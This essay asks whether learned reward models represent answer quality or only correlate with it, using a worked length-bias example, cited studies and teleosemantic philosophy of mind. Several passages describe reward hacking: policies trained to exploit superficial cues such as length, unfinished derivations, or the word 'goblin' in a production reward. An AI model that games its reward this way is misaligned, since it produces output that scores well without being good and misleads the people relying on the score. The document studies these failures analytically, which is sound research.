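# Do learned reward models represent the quality they grade, or only correlate with it?

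## What is a reward model, and why does accuracy not settle what it represents?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward, that estimates how good the answer is. Developers of language models build reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful reply or a good summary, but most people can tell which of two replies they like better. The network learns from a large collection of these choices and then scores new answers far faster and more cheaply than people could.

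The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists other uses, including filtering training data and picking the best of several answers when a user makes a request. In all these uses, people treat the score as a measure of quality, meaning whatever property the score should measure for the task, such as correctness for a sum or faithfulness to the source for a summary.

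Good answers are often longer, better formatted and more confident in tone than bad ones, but none of these features makes an answer good. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes reward models whose scores follow length and formatting because those features were correlated with the preferred answers in the training data. It can take a long time to tell whether a reward model's scores follow quality or only the features that usually accompany it.

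### From a language model to a score

Construction starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model ends in an output layer that turns its activations (the numbers it computes internally while it processes an input) into a probability for every token, a word or piece of a word, in its vocabulary. The developer takes that layer off and, as Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, describe, puts on a head that yields a single number. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, writes the head as

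r = w·h + b

where h is the list of activations at the final token, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an open reward model that Nadaf examined, has 32 layers and 4,096 activations at that point. Its reward is therefore a weighted sum of 4,096 numbers, and any assessment of the answer has to take place in the layers before the sum. (Some designs are more elaborate. ArmoRM, the other model in Nadaf's study, scores 19 objectives separately and mixes them in proportions that depend on the prompt.)

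The training data consist of preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with a label saying which one a rater preferred. The rater is often a person, though Malik and colleagues note that automatic checks and other language models also supply labels. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), with sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

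Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. The loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the rater's choice. Training adjusts w, and usually the layers beneath it too, until the average loss over all pairs is small.

This loss depends only on differences between scores. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding any constant to all the scores for a given prompt leaves the fit unchanged. So a reward of 3 means nothing on its own, and a 3 on one prompt does not necessarily indicate a better response than a 2 on another. The loss also has no term for quality. It is calculated from text and raters' choices, so any computation on the text that predicts those choices will lower it.

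### Judges, rubrics and steps

A grader is any learned system that scores or ranks outputs, and a reward model is one kind of grader. An LLM judge is a language model that a developer prompts to score answers or choose between them in words. It needs no new output head and can explain its verdict, which *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes as an advantage over giving only a number. A rubric grader uses a rubric, which Shan and Shao (2026) define in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* as a structured set of criteria. A judge or other grader scores the answer on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum of those scores. A process reward model scores the intermediate steps of a solution, while an outcome reward model scores only the final result.

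In 2026 all of these are in use, often side by side. *GLM-5* (2026), a language model's technical report, describes grading general conversation with a mixture of fixed rules, outcome reward models, and generative reward models, which are language models that write the evaluation themselves. It reports that outcome reward models give steadier signals but are easier for a policy to exploit through superficial patterns, while generative ones resist exploitation better but give noisier scores. For mathematics, science and code, it describes judge models or other evaluation systems that return only a pass or fail. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes dropping scalar reward models altogether. The policy itself judges tasks that are hard to verify, using rubric-guided data, and simple rules or test cases cover the easy ones. Rubric grading has spread to fields such as medicine, where *Rubricon* (2026)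 reports training a nine-billion-parameter model on 1,204 health prompts with automatically written rubrics. Process reward models are used mainly in mathematics and code, where a single step can be plainly wrong. Tests of these models measure whether they can find that step, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cautions that this is a different property from the ability to tell right final answers from wrong ones.

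That survey also warns against circular tests, in which the judge that supplied the training reward, or a closely related model, also does the final evaluation. The Rubricon experiment came close to this. It used Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to score answers both during training and in the final test, although the final test used criteria written by experts. If the policy had learned habits that Gemini scores too highly, the final test could have overrated them too.

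### A thousand pairs

An invented example with a plain reward model, the easiest case to calculate, shows the difficulty. It has 1,000 preference pairs, each with one correct and one wrong answer. In 800 pairs the correct answer is longer, and raters choose it 760 times (95%). In the other 200 it is shorter, and raters choose it 150 times (75%). The raters are usually right, but length also influences their choices.

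Now fit a reward model with only two inputs,

r = a·correct + b·long

where "correct" is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and "long" is 1 for the longer answer of the pair and 0 for the shorter. In the 800 pairs the correct answer scores a + b and the wrong one scores 0, a gap of a + b. The Bradley-Terry fit is best when sigmoid(a + b) equals the observed 95%, which makes a + b = ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19, or 2.94. In the 200 pairs the correct answer scores a and the wrong one b, so the gap is a − b, and the same reasoning gives a − b = ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or 1.10. Two equations, two unknowns: a = 2.02 and b = 0.92.

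This grader gives length substantial weight. For comparison, a second grader has no length term. Raters chose the correct answer in 910 of 1,000 pairs, so its single fitted weight, on correctness, is ln(0.91/0.09), or 2.31. A third grader uses only length and gives the longer answer the higher score. The table counts the pairs in which each grader gives the higher score to the answer the rater chose.

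| Grader | Correct answer longer (800 pairs) | Correct answer shorter (200 pairs) | Agreement with raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.02·correct + 0.92·long | 760 | 150 | 91% |
| 2.31·correct | 760 | 150 | 91% |
| length alone | 760 | 50 | 81% |

The first two rows are identical because agreement with raters depends only on which answer scores higher. The correct answer always scores higher as long as a is larger than b and b is not so negative that it reverses the order. A grader with a = 2.02 and b = 2.00 would also reach 91%. No other way of using these two inputs could do better, because the grader already scores the majority's choice higher in both groups of pairs.

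Checking against the truth instead of the raters does not distinguish the two graders either, because both put the correct answer first in all 1,000 pairs. Restricting the test to the 200 conflict pairs, where the better answer has the worse surface cues, exposes the grader that uses length alone. Its agreement with the raters falls to 25%, but the other two still tie at 75%.

The two graders do differ on pairs that the data never contained. When two correct answers differ in length, the grader without a length term predicts an even split, while the fitted one gives the longer answer a lead of 0.92, or a 72% chance that a rater prefers it. The Ties part of Malik and colleagues' benchmark uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well if every right answer outscores every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong exceeds the spread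 among the right ones. This check is sensible, but the fitted grader would still pass it, since its smallest gap between right and wrong is 1.10 and its spread among right answers is 0.92.

So far, the grader in the example has been given correctness directly as an input. A real network gets only tokens, and has to compute from them something that goes along with correctness. There may be many candidates, such as a worked derivation, a tone without hedges, or expert vocabulary. Suppose that in these 1,000 pairs every correct answer shows its working and no wrong answer does. If we replace "correct" with "shows its working", the fit gives the same 2.02, 0.92 and 91%. Nothing in the pairs could distinguish this grader from the first one, and here looking at the size of the weights would not help either. Srivastava and colleagues assume that features of this sort are unknown and far more numerous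 than the attributes that make an answer good, which seems right for ordinary prose.

### Equal accuracy in real reward models

Reward models with nearly the same accuracy can still rank different answers highest. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed within a size. For each task, they then fine-tuned every model into a reward model five times on the same preference data, which gave 25 reward models per size. On held-out pairs for summaries and helpful dialogue, accuracy averaged between 66% and 71% depending on size, with a standard deviation of at most 0.8 points. But when the researchers used each reward model to pick the best of 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different answers more than half the time.

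Different choices among the 16 answers could be harmless if several were about equally good, but the reward models also scored one another's choices lower than their own. Some drop is inevitable, because picking the top-scoring answer favours whatever the picking model overrates. But the drop was smaller between models from the same pretraining run than between models from different runs, so models from the same run seem to have shared errors that did not come from the preference data. The models had at most three billion parameters, which is small by present standards, though the gap did not close with size.

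The scores of newer reward models also depend on pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma, two families of open language models. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. In earlier work with this method, a Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. The 2026 study found a similar split across the ten models. Llama-based models ranked words for achievement higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words for attachment higher. The split appeared again when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data. The effect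 was of medium size, and one-word answers to a question without a right answer are far from normal use. Still, the study is fairly direct evidence that the base model determines the scores that the preference data leave open.

Accuracy also depends on whose answers are in the test. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmarks use a fixed set of answers, while in RLHF the reward model scores only what the current policy writes, so accuracy on one can be a misleading guide to accuracy on the other. Malik and colleagues found that training can go much worse when the reward model does not come from the same model family as the policy, so choosing the top scorer on their benchmark does not ensure a good policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), researchers trained policies against successive versions of one judge, and the most accurate version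 was not the best one for training. These training results show that a developer cannot tell from a grader's accuracy how useful it will be in training. They do not show that the graders scored the wrong thing, because training can go badly for reasons unrelated to surface cues. For instance, a policy has little to learn from rewards that barely vary between answers.

### The question, and what depends on it

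In the example, the first term of the fitted grader corresponds to some state in the network that is high for correct answers and adds 2.02 to their score. The question is whether that state represents correctness or only correlates with it. If it represents correctness, the grader makes a mistake about correctness when the state is high for a wrong answer. If it merely registers worked derivations, which correlated with correctness in the 1,000 pairs, then the state has correctly registered a derivation in the wrong answer, and people are mistaken if they read the score as a measure of correctness. Philosophers have theories of when a state represents something and when it only correlates with it, but the grader's 91% accuracy is compatible with both possibilities.

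This matters in practice when a policy is trained against the score. The split of 800 to 200 describes one batch of answers. The policy writes new ones, and training pushes it towards whatever raises the reward, whether or not the old proportions hold. Under the fitted grader, a longer answer gets the extra 0.92 even when it is wrong. If the first term responds to derivations, a policy can also raise its reward by writing derivations that don't reach a valid result.

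OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case from production. The company had trained its models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality, using a reward meant to encourage a playful style. Staff later compared outputs on the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", and in 76.2% of the datasets they audited, that reward tended to score the outputs with those words higher. Nerdy conversations made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to conversations where the reward had never applied. Creature words had evidently correlated with playfulness closely enough that the reward favored the words themselves, which OpenAI had not intended.

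Two reward models with the same 91% accuracy can also need different repairs, depending on whether they represent correctness. If a network has a usable internal state for correctness but its reward head mixes in length, a developer might correct the head, or subtract the length term, and keep the rest. If the network has only a stand-in for correctness, reweighting length won't help, and the developer needs new pairs in which the correct response doesn't score higher on the stand-in.

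## What is the difference between representing and correlating?

The number of rings in a trunk goes along with the age of the tree, and smoke goes along with fire. Philosophers call this relation natural information. A reward that agrees with raters on 91% of pairs has it too, since the number carries information about the raters' choices. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, use the usual statistical definition: one variable carries information about another if their mutual information is positive. For variables X and Y, mutual information is

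I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) · log₂[p(x,y) / (p(x)·p(y))]

where the sum runs over all combinations of values. It is zero when X and Y are independent and positive otherwise.

Suppose that over 1,000 days, a hillside has a fire on 100 days, and smoke is visible on 90 of those days and on 10 of the other 900. The mutual information between smoke and fire is then 0.34 bits per day, out of the 0.47 bits needed to determine whether there is a fire. Smoke is therefore a good but imperfect sign of fire. Swapping the two variables gives the same 0.34 bits, which suggests that representation requires more than mutual information, because we wouldn't say that fire represents smoke.

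A bigger problem is that natural information cannot be false. A watcher who calls the fire brigade on one of the 10 days with smoke but no fire has made a mistake. Mann and Pain call signs like smoke cues, and point out that people can misread a cue although the cue cannot be false. Smoke also carries information about many things at once, including dry weather, hot air and careless campers, and the formula does not single out any of them as what the smoke is about. The invented grader's internal state had the same problem, since it correlated equally well with correct answers and with worked derivations.

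A tighter correlation would not amount to representation. Fred Dretske defined a strict relation called indication, in which a state R indicates a condition C only if C actually holds and the probability of C given R is one, under certain background conditions. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives his example of a doorbell. If the doorbells in a neighbourhood ring only when a person presses them, a ring indicates a visitor. If people start making doorbells out of nuts, and squirrels start pressing them, a ring no longer indicates a visitor. By this definition, a ring without a visitor cannot be a wrong indication of a visitor, because it does not indicate one at all.

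### The paper and the cat

If a mental state represented whatever caused it, it could never be wrong. Suppose that cats cause a certain state in you, and that you then glimpse some crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat. Because the paper also caused the state, the state would mean "cat or crumpled paper", and you would be right, since crumpled paper was there. The same would be true of any other mistake, because whatever caused it would be part of what the state means.

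Philosophers call this difficulty the disjunction problem, after the "or" in "cats or crumpled paper". Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind who became a leading critic of the theories below, made it famous. The problem also arises without anyone making a mistake. If a friend's story about a childhood dog reminds you of your old cat, talk of dogs has caused your cat state, but the state does not mean "cats or talk of dogs".

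One way out is to count only the causes that operate in good conditions, such as daylight and a short distance. But good conditions can't be defined as those in which the viewer gets it right, because getting it right is what the theory is supposed to explain. The theories in the rest of this section, known together as teleosemantics, explain getting it right in terms of biological functions.

### Functions a thing can fail to perform

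A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function, because hearts exist today because pumping helped the ancestors of the animals that have them. A thing's selected function is the effect for which selection kept or copied it in the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives Karen Neander's definition for physiology, which requires that items of the same type did something that contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors, and that natural selection favoured the underlying genes because of it.

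A thing can have a selected function that it cannot perform now, or that things of its kind rarely perform. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it cannot secrete any. Nearly every sperm dies without fertilising an egg, but fertilisation is still what sperm are for. Selected functions set a standard that a particular state can fall short of, and teleosemantic theories use this standard to explain error.

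Processes other than evolution can also supply functions. David Papineau, whose theory appears below, includes learning, Dretske includes conditioning, and Justin Garson argues that the selective retention of connections in a brain counts too. Whether training a neural network can supply functions is a further question.

Donald Davidson imagined a freak collision of particles that produces an exact replica of him, which philosophers call Swampman. Swampman talks as Davidson did, but he has no history of selection. The usual definitions tie function to that history, so they imply that his organs have no functions and his brain states have no content. Many people find this absurd. Neander and Ruth Millikan reply that the intuition is false, much as it was false in 1700 that there could be water without H2O, however natural that seemed. A few philosophers drop the history instead. Bence Nanay,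 for example, defines a function by what would contribute to an organism's fitness. Anyone who keeps the historical definition has to accept that a complete description of a system's present structure may not determine what its states represent.

### The frog, the bacterium and five definitions

Two organisms have served as test cases for theories of representation since the 1980s. A frog flicks its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, and usually gets a fly. Some marine bacteria that cannot tolerate oxygen carry tiny internal magnets called magnetosomes. The magnets line up with magnetic north, which steers the bacteria down to oxygen-free mud. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can instead steer them up into oxygen, which kills them. The bacteria then seem to be mistaken about where the mud is, just as a frog that snaps at a pellet seems to mistake it for a fly. The theories differ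 on whether these are really mistakes.

From 1986 on, Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. This allows for error, because a state can fail to indicate what it is supposed to. Dretske saw that the bacterium poses a problem for this view. Its internal magnet indicates oxygen-free mud by indicating magnetic north, so any selection for one was also selection for the other. When a bar magnet leads the bacterium to its death, the internal magnet is in error if its function is to indicate the mud, but not if its function is to indicate the local direction of the field.

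The problem of distal content is to explain how a state can represent a distant cause when it also correlates with nearer ones. When you see a chair across the room, your visual state correlates with the chair, the light coming from it and the pattern on your retinas. You try to sit on the chair rather than the light, so the state must somehow represent the chair.

Dretske's solution was to require learning. If an animal can keep acquiring new ways of detecting the same thing, there is no fixed list of near causes that its state could be about instead. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so the list is complete by then. The requirement would also deny determinate content to innate states, and Dretske later seems to have dropped it as a general condition. His strict notion of indication caused a separate problem. Selection can favour a state for indicating C only if the state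 already indicates C, so the state must never occur without C while selection is under way. Fodor doubted that real animals often meet this condition.

Ruth Millikan focused on how a signal is used. In her theory, a producer makes a representation and a consumer acts on it, and selection or learning has fitted these two systems to each other. Such consumers survived because they succeeded in a particular way, and the representation's content is the condition it had to match for them to succeed in that way.

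Her example of the beaver shows how to apply this. A beaver slaps the water with its tail, and the beavers nearby dive. The splash means whatever had to be true when diving helped those beavers' ancestors. Diving helped by getting them away from danger, so the splash means that there is danger near that place at that time. A splash at another place or time means danger there and then, so the signals form a system in which a change in the signal corresponds to a change in the world.

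In the frog, the visual system is the producer and the prey-catching system is the consumer. Catching prey helped ancestral frogs only when there was something nutritious in front of them, so Millikan's content is "frog food here now". The bacterium's steering system did its job when its internal magnet pointed towards less oxygen, so the magnet's direction means "less oxygen this way". On this account, snapping at a pellet and following a bar magnet are both errors. Near causes, such as the light reflected from a fly, are also less of a problem, because the light did not feed the frog. Even so, the earlier *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry questions whether Millikan has excluded them completely, since an ancestral frog could not normally catch a fly unless light from it reached the frog's eyes.

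In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) states the idea as a schema. Suppose a consumer whose function is to achieve an end E responds to a state R with behaviour B. Then R represents C, the condition that ensures that B achieves E. For example, vervet monkeys run into trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. These responses suit leopards, eagles and snakes respectively, so those are the dangers the calls represent.

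If an animal has desires, they set its goals. If you want food and a belief sends you to the fridge, the belief is true if there is food in the fridge, because then the trip satisfies your desire. Frogs probably have no such desires, so Papineau instead uses the function specific to the frog's prey-catching system. That system contributes to digestion and survival, but its specific function is to catch insects. If the frog catches an insect but doesn't swallow it, some other part has failed. The frog's state therefore means "flying insect there". By the same reasoning, the magnet's direction should mean that oxygen-free mud lies that way, since the steering system's specific function is to reach it.

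**Neander.** Karen Neander returned to the causes of a state, but only to those that the producing system was selected to respond to. In her definition, a sensory state R represents C, and not some nearer cause P, if two conditions hold:

1. Selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C.
2. If selection also favoured it for producing R in response to P, this was because responding to P was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

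Condition 2 rules out the light from a passing fly as what the frog represents. The light is a nearer cause of the frog's response than the fly's visible features are, but the frog responds to the light as a means of responding to those features. Condition 1 rules out food, because a frog's eye is not sensitive to nutritional value and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had. That leaves "something small, dark and moving", so a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet is making no mistake. Frogs with certain brain damage do misrepresent when they snap at an experimenter's hand or at their own legs.

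Neander wrote her definition for sensory and perceptual systems, and a bacterium may not have such a system. If the definition applies, the direction of the bacterium's magnet represents something about magnetism, since the magnet does not respond to oxygen. The bar magnet then causes an error if the direction represents the Earth's field, but not if it represents only the field at that spot.

Nicholas Shea (2018) bases his account of representation on what a system achieves. A system that represents has internal parts that stand in usable relations to the world, such as correlation or similarity of structure, and through these relations it brings about certain outcomes. Selection, learning or the system's own survival must have stabilised these outcomes, and they must be robust, meaning that the system produces them in response to a range of inputs and under a range of conditions. A part's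 content is what explains how the system achieves these outcomes. This account does not need a clean division between parts that produce representations and parts that consume them, which is an advantage when applying it to brains, where most parts both send and receive.

For the frog, Shea's approach gives something close to Millikan's or Papineau's answer, because the stabilised outcome is catching prey. The bacterium may not count as representing anything, because its outcome may not be robust. Shea gives the example of a plant that closes its flowers. This outcome is not robust if only a change in temperature triggers it, but it is minimally robust if light does too. A bacterium that steers by its magnet alone seems similar to the plant that responds only to temperature.

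In the table, the bacterium entries for Papineau, Neander and Shea apply their definitions.

| Theory | What the frog's state means | Is snapping at a pellet an error? | What the magnet's direction means | Does the bar magnet cause an error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | fly or dark speck, undecided without learning | undecided | north or oxygen-free mud, undecided without learning | undecided |
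| Millikan | frog food | yes | less oxygen this way | yes |
| Papineau | flying insect | yes | oxygen-free mud this way | yes |
| Neander | something small, dark and moving | no | magnetic north | only if north means the Earth's field |
| Shea | roughly as Millikan or Papineau | yes | probably nothing | does not arise |

### Causes or uses

Most of the disagreement is about whether content depends on what a system responds to or on what its user needs. Paul Pietroski illustrates the question with imaginary creatures called kimu. They are colour-blind, and predators called snorf hunt them in the valley at dawn. A mutation then gives some kimu an enjoyable brain state triggered by red things. These kimu climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise, and the mutation spreads only because the climb takes them away from the snorf.

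Pietroski thinks it is obvious that the new state means "red". The kimu may never have seen a snorf, and if you plant a red flag among snorf, the kimu will eagerly walk up to it. Neander's definition also gives "red". On Millikan's theory, though, the state means something like "no snorf this way", because only the absence of snorf explains why climbing helped. She accepts this result and argues that a state need not represent what causes it. Otherwise a tortoise could hardly represent food, since nutritional value is invisible.

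Papineau's reply seems better. He suggests that Pietroski's readers imagine the kimu with a general sense of sight that could also help them find apples or avoid blood. If it did, redness might well be the one condition that made sense of all its uses, and so would be its content under a theory based on use. But a state that only sends the kimu away from snorf has one use, which makes "no snorf" a less strange content for it. So a state's content can change when it gains more uses, even if its causes stay the same.

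Neander's side can appeal to standard theories of vision, in which the brain works out surface features such as shape and motion before anything hidden behind them. If the frog's early visual state meant "food", it would skip that first stage. This is a good argument about early vision, but it doesn't establish what a later state means when that state directly guides an action.

It is also debatable how much weight the kimu example deserves. Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, quote Shea's remark that it is unclear why intuitions about states below the level of the person "should be reliable at all". They favour a pluralism in which different notions of content suit different scientific explanations. That is reasonable for explaining behaviour, but it does not settle whether the frog was wrong about the pellet. Someone who wants to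 count errors still has to choose a notion of content first.

Use-based theories have the advantage of allowing a signal to represent something it tracks badly, which matters for anything with an accuracy score. Papineau supposes that vervets give the eagle call on the slightest pretext, so that clouds and aeroplanes cause most of the calls. The call still means "eagle", because it persisted thanks to the few times it was true. A needless upward glance does little harm, but missing an eagle can be fatal. A different signal may track the same thing well and still be only a cue.

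### Can functions deliver a definite content?

Fodor thought that a history of selection could not settle which of two properties an animal's state represents if the two always occur together. Suppose that all the flies in a frog's pond are small, dark and moving, and that everything small, dark and moving there is a fly. Snapping at flies and snapping at dark specks would then have helped frogs equally, and Fodor saw nothing in the history to make one of them the function. The usual reply is that selection depends on what causes animals to survive. Hearts have always made a thumping sound as they pump, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so only pumping is a function.

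That reply works for the heart but not for the frog, because detecting the speck and eating the fly both contributed to survival, the first by leading to the second. Neander illustrated the problem with a change in antelopes' haemoglobin that increased their oxygen uptake, which let them graze higher up, where better pasture kept them healthier. Selection favoured the change for all of these effects, so "what selection favoured it for" refers to the whole chain rather than any single effect.

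Each theory uses an extra rule to pick a link in the chain. Neander picks what the producer responds to, Millikan picks what explains the consumer's success, and Papineau picks the effect that is the component's own job. Others have proposed combinations. Nicholas Agar says the frog represents "small, dark, moving food", and Manolo Martínez says it represents the natural kind that explains why these properties occur together, which amounts to "fly". Karl Bergman accepts that the frog's content is indeterminate and compares it to ordinary vagueness, which would explain why philosophers have long disagreed about it. But this indeterminacy is more serious than most vagueness, because the choice between "fly" and "dark speck" decides whether a frog fed on pellets is always wrong or always right.

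Millikan's definition may also make content too specific. Ancestral frogs benefited from eating a fly only when it carried no disease and no crow stood nearby, so perhaps the frog's state means "healthy food with no crow about". Millikan replies that the state could mean this only if the visual system had the function of producing states that match that condition. She adds that this would require some sensitivity to signs of disease and crows, which frogs lack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is unclear how this reply fits her original view. The reply lets the producer's sensitivity limit the content, which moves Millikan some way towards Neander.

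Millikan objects to theories like Dretske's on the grounds that no system can have the function of producing a correlation. A correlation holds across a whole class of cases, such as between all the "red" states in human visual systems and all the red things that people look at. One person's visual system cannot have the job of making sure that another person's responds only to red. It may produce states that correlate with red when it works properly, but she considers this a side effect, like the thumping of the heart. Neander's definition answers this objection by replacing the general correlation with a single causal response. A visual system can have the function of going into a certain state when something red is in front of it, regardless of how other people's visual systems respond.

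A related argument is that functions are always effects, so a function cannot determine what a state's causes should be. Neander answers that responding to something is an effect that includes its cause. Shea (2007) accepts the conclusion but adds information as a separate requirement, since a theory of content can use things besides functions. Either answer seems enough to preserve a role for correlation, but neither makes correlation sufficient for representation.

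Mann and Pain defend Millikan against the charge that a correlation with a function attached is still only a correlation. They accept that claim but say that Millikan doesn't explain content that way. On her theory, what a signal should match is determined by how its producer and consumer have adapted to each other, and the signal can fail to match it on any given occasion. When a shadow triggers a frog's snap, for example, the signal is false because there is no fly for it to match.

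One of their opponents, John Haugeland, doubted that biology could make a whole species wrong. He imagined birds that avoid yellow butterflies because most of the poisonous ones are yellow. A quirk of their eyes makes them also avoid some harmless butterflies with red and green stripes. All the birds do this, and all are healthy, so Haugeland saw no sense in which the species mistakes the stripes for yellow. He may be right that the birds aren't wrong about the color. But if the internal state that guides their avoidance does so because avoidance spared earlier birds from poison, the state means "poisonous" under Millikan's definition. Every bird is then wrong about the striped butterflies, even though the error is built into its eyes.

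In a blog post, *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Gualtiero asked whether the project of explaining content in natural terms had failed. Frances Egan, a philosopher of cognitive science, commented that neither informational nor teleological theories pick out content as fine-grained and determinate as we take the content of mental representations to be. Whatever natural relation connects your thoughts about cows to cows also connects those thoughts to undetached parts of cows and to brief temporal stages of cows. She did not expect minor changes to any of the theories to fix this.

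Dan Ryder replied in the same discussion that the most natural causal explanation of why a tracking system evolved is in terms of objects, not their undetached parts, just as physicists say that electrons are attracted by protons, not by their undetached parts. He argued that anyone who denies that some descriptions are more natural than others has a problem with all of science, not just teleosemantics. Ken Aizawa then returned to the frog, replying that it is also perfectly natural to say that the frog gets flies by representing moving black dots, or that a monkey gets fruit by representing red, roundish things.

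Aizawa's version of the doubt is more serious in practice. A cow and its undetached parts are always in the same place, so no observation or decision will ever depend on which of them a thought is about. But a black dot may be a thrown pellet rather than a fly, so it can matter whether a representation is about flies or black dots. Ryder's appeal to natural explanations does not settle which it is about, because both descriptions are natural. That depends on whether the particular system's producer or its consumer fixes the content.

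Determining whether a signal represents something therefore requires facts about its history and use that no correlation can supply, however strong. The historical facts are which effects kept the mechanism in existence and what it could respond to while it was under selection. The facts about use are what acts on the signal and the condition under which those actions succeed.

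## What does training select a reward model to track?

If a reward model's internal states have selected functions, those functions come from training, since the model has no ancestors that survived because they graded well. During training, an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the network's weights many thousands of times to lower the loss. The states therefore have selected functions only if gradient descent resembles natural selection closely enough to supply them. If it does, we also need to know which properties of an answer it selects the network to track.

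### Gradient descent as selection

Natural selection works on a population whose members vary, pass on their traits, and leave more or fewer offspring because of those traits. Gradient descent adjusts a single network, which leaves no offspring. For each weight, the algorithm calculates how the loss would change if the weight were slightly higher, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) describes this as making small changes and checking whether they would have improved the network's error score, although the rival variants exist only in the calculation.

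The invented reward model, with one weight for correctness and one for length, is simple enough to follow through a single step. Start with the grader that uses correctness alone, which predicts that raters choose the correct answer 91% of the time. In the 800 pairs where the correct answer is longer, they choose it 95% of the time, 4 points more than predicted. In the 200 conflict pairs they choose it 75% of the time, 16 points less. Both errors push the length weight up, and with a step size of 1 it rises by

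0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.064

The correctness weight doesn't change at this step because the two errors' effects on it cancel (0.032 − 0.032 = 0). Further steps bring the weights to 2.02 for correctness and 0.92 for length. At those values the predictions match the raters in both groups, so the weights stop changing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows functions to come from natural selection or some similar process, which leaves open how similar the process must be. Conditioning is quite different from natural selection. A rat that gets food for pressing a lever presses it more often, and Dretske holds that such a history can give functions to the rat's internal states, even though the rat has no rivals and isn't copied. Gradient descent resembles conditioning in that a change stays in the network because of its effect on an outcome. One difference is that the rat has to press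 the lever before food can reinforce the pressing, while gradient descent computes the effect of a change before making it.

Garson's theory of differential retention comes closer still. It says a connection in a brain can have a function because it outlasted other connections by doing something useful, even if it never reproduced. The connections must belong to a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting. Otherwise a hard rock that outlasts the soft ones on a beach would have the function of being hard. The weights of a network mostly meet this requirement. They all respond to the same prediction error, so once the correctness term predicts most of the choices, less error is left to strengthen anything else. Many training recipes also shrink every weight slightly at each step, so a weight that doesn't help reduce the loss shrinks toward zero.

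Several philosophers accept that training can supply functions. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language model training meets the selection condition. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recommends Shea's theory for such models because the theory relaxes the requirement for an evolutionary past. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, uses small language models as test cases for a theory of how selection shapes representations.

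Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, is more doubtful. Learning can produce what Wu calls statistical encodings, which compress the regularities in data, without producing states that a system uses for what they are about. Wu is concerned with states whose failures count as failures within the system's own organisation, not only to an observer. A trained reward model probably has no such states, since nothing in it registers that a score was wrong. But a frog that snaps at a pellet may not register its mistake either, so Wu's requirement is stricter than that of most teleosemantic theories. Anyone who counts learning as a source of functions has little reason to exclude gradient descent.

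### Identical weights without a history

Suppose that a faulty storage device fills with random numbers that happen to match, one for one, the 8 billion weights of a trained reward model. This is Swampman in a form that could run on a server. The chance-built copy gives every answer exactly the score that the original gives it. Yet if functions come from training, the original's states can be wrong about what training selected them to track, and the copy's states cannot be wrong about anything. (An ordinary downloaded copy is a different matter. Its weights have their values because training produced those values in the original, so it shares the original's history.)

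*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) avoids this result by defining functions without reference to history. It proposes "deployment functions", which come from what people design, deploy or use a system to do. A component's function is whatever it does that contributes to the system's purpose, even if nobody knows the component exists. The paper's example is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that would withstand the sea, so the plates have the function of resisting fracture. By the same reasoning, the chance-built copy gets functions as soon as someone uses it to grade answers.

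The paper also argues that interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of networks, usually want to explain how a model performs the tasks people now use it for, and that its training history is often irrelevant to this. This seems right about much of their work. The copy would need the same safety checks as the original and would fail them in the same places. But training history, unlike present use, explains why the network has these weights and not others, and so what its scores are likely to track when it grades a new kind of answer.

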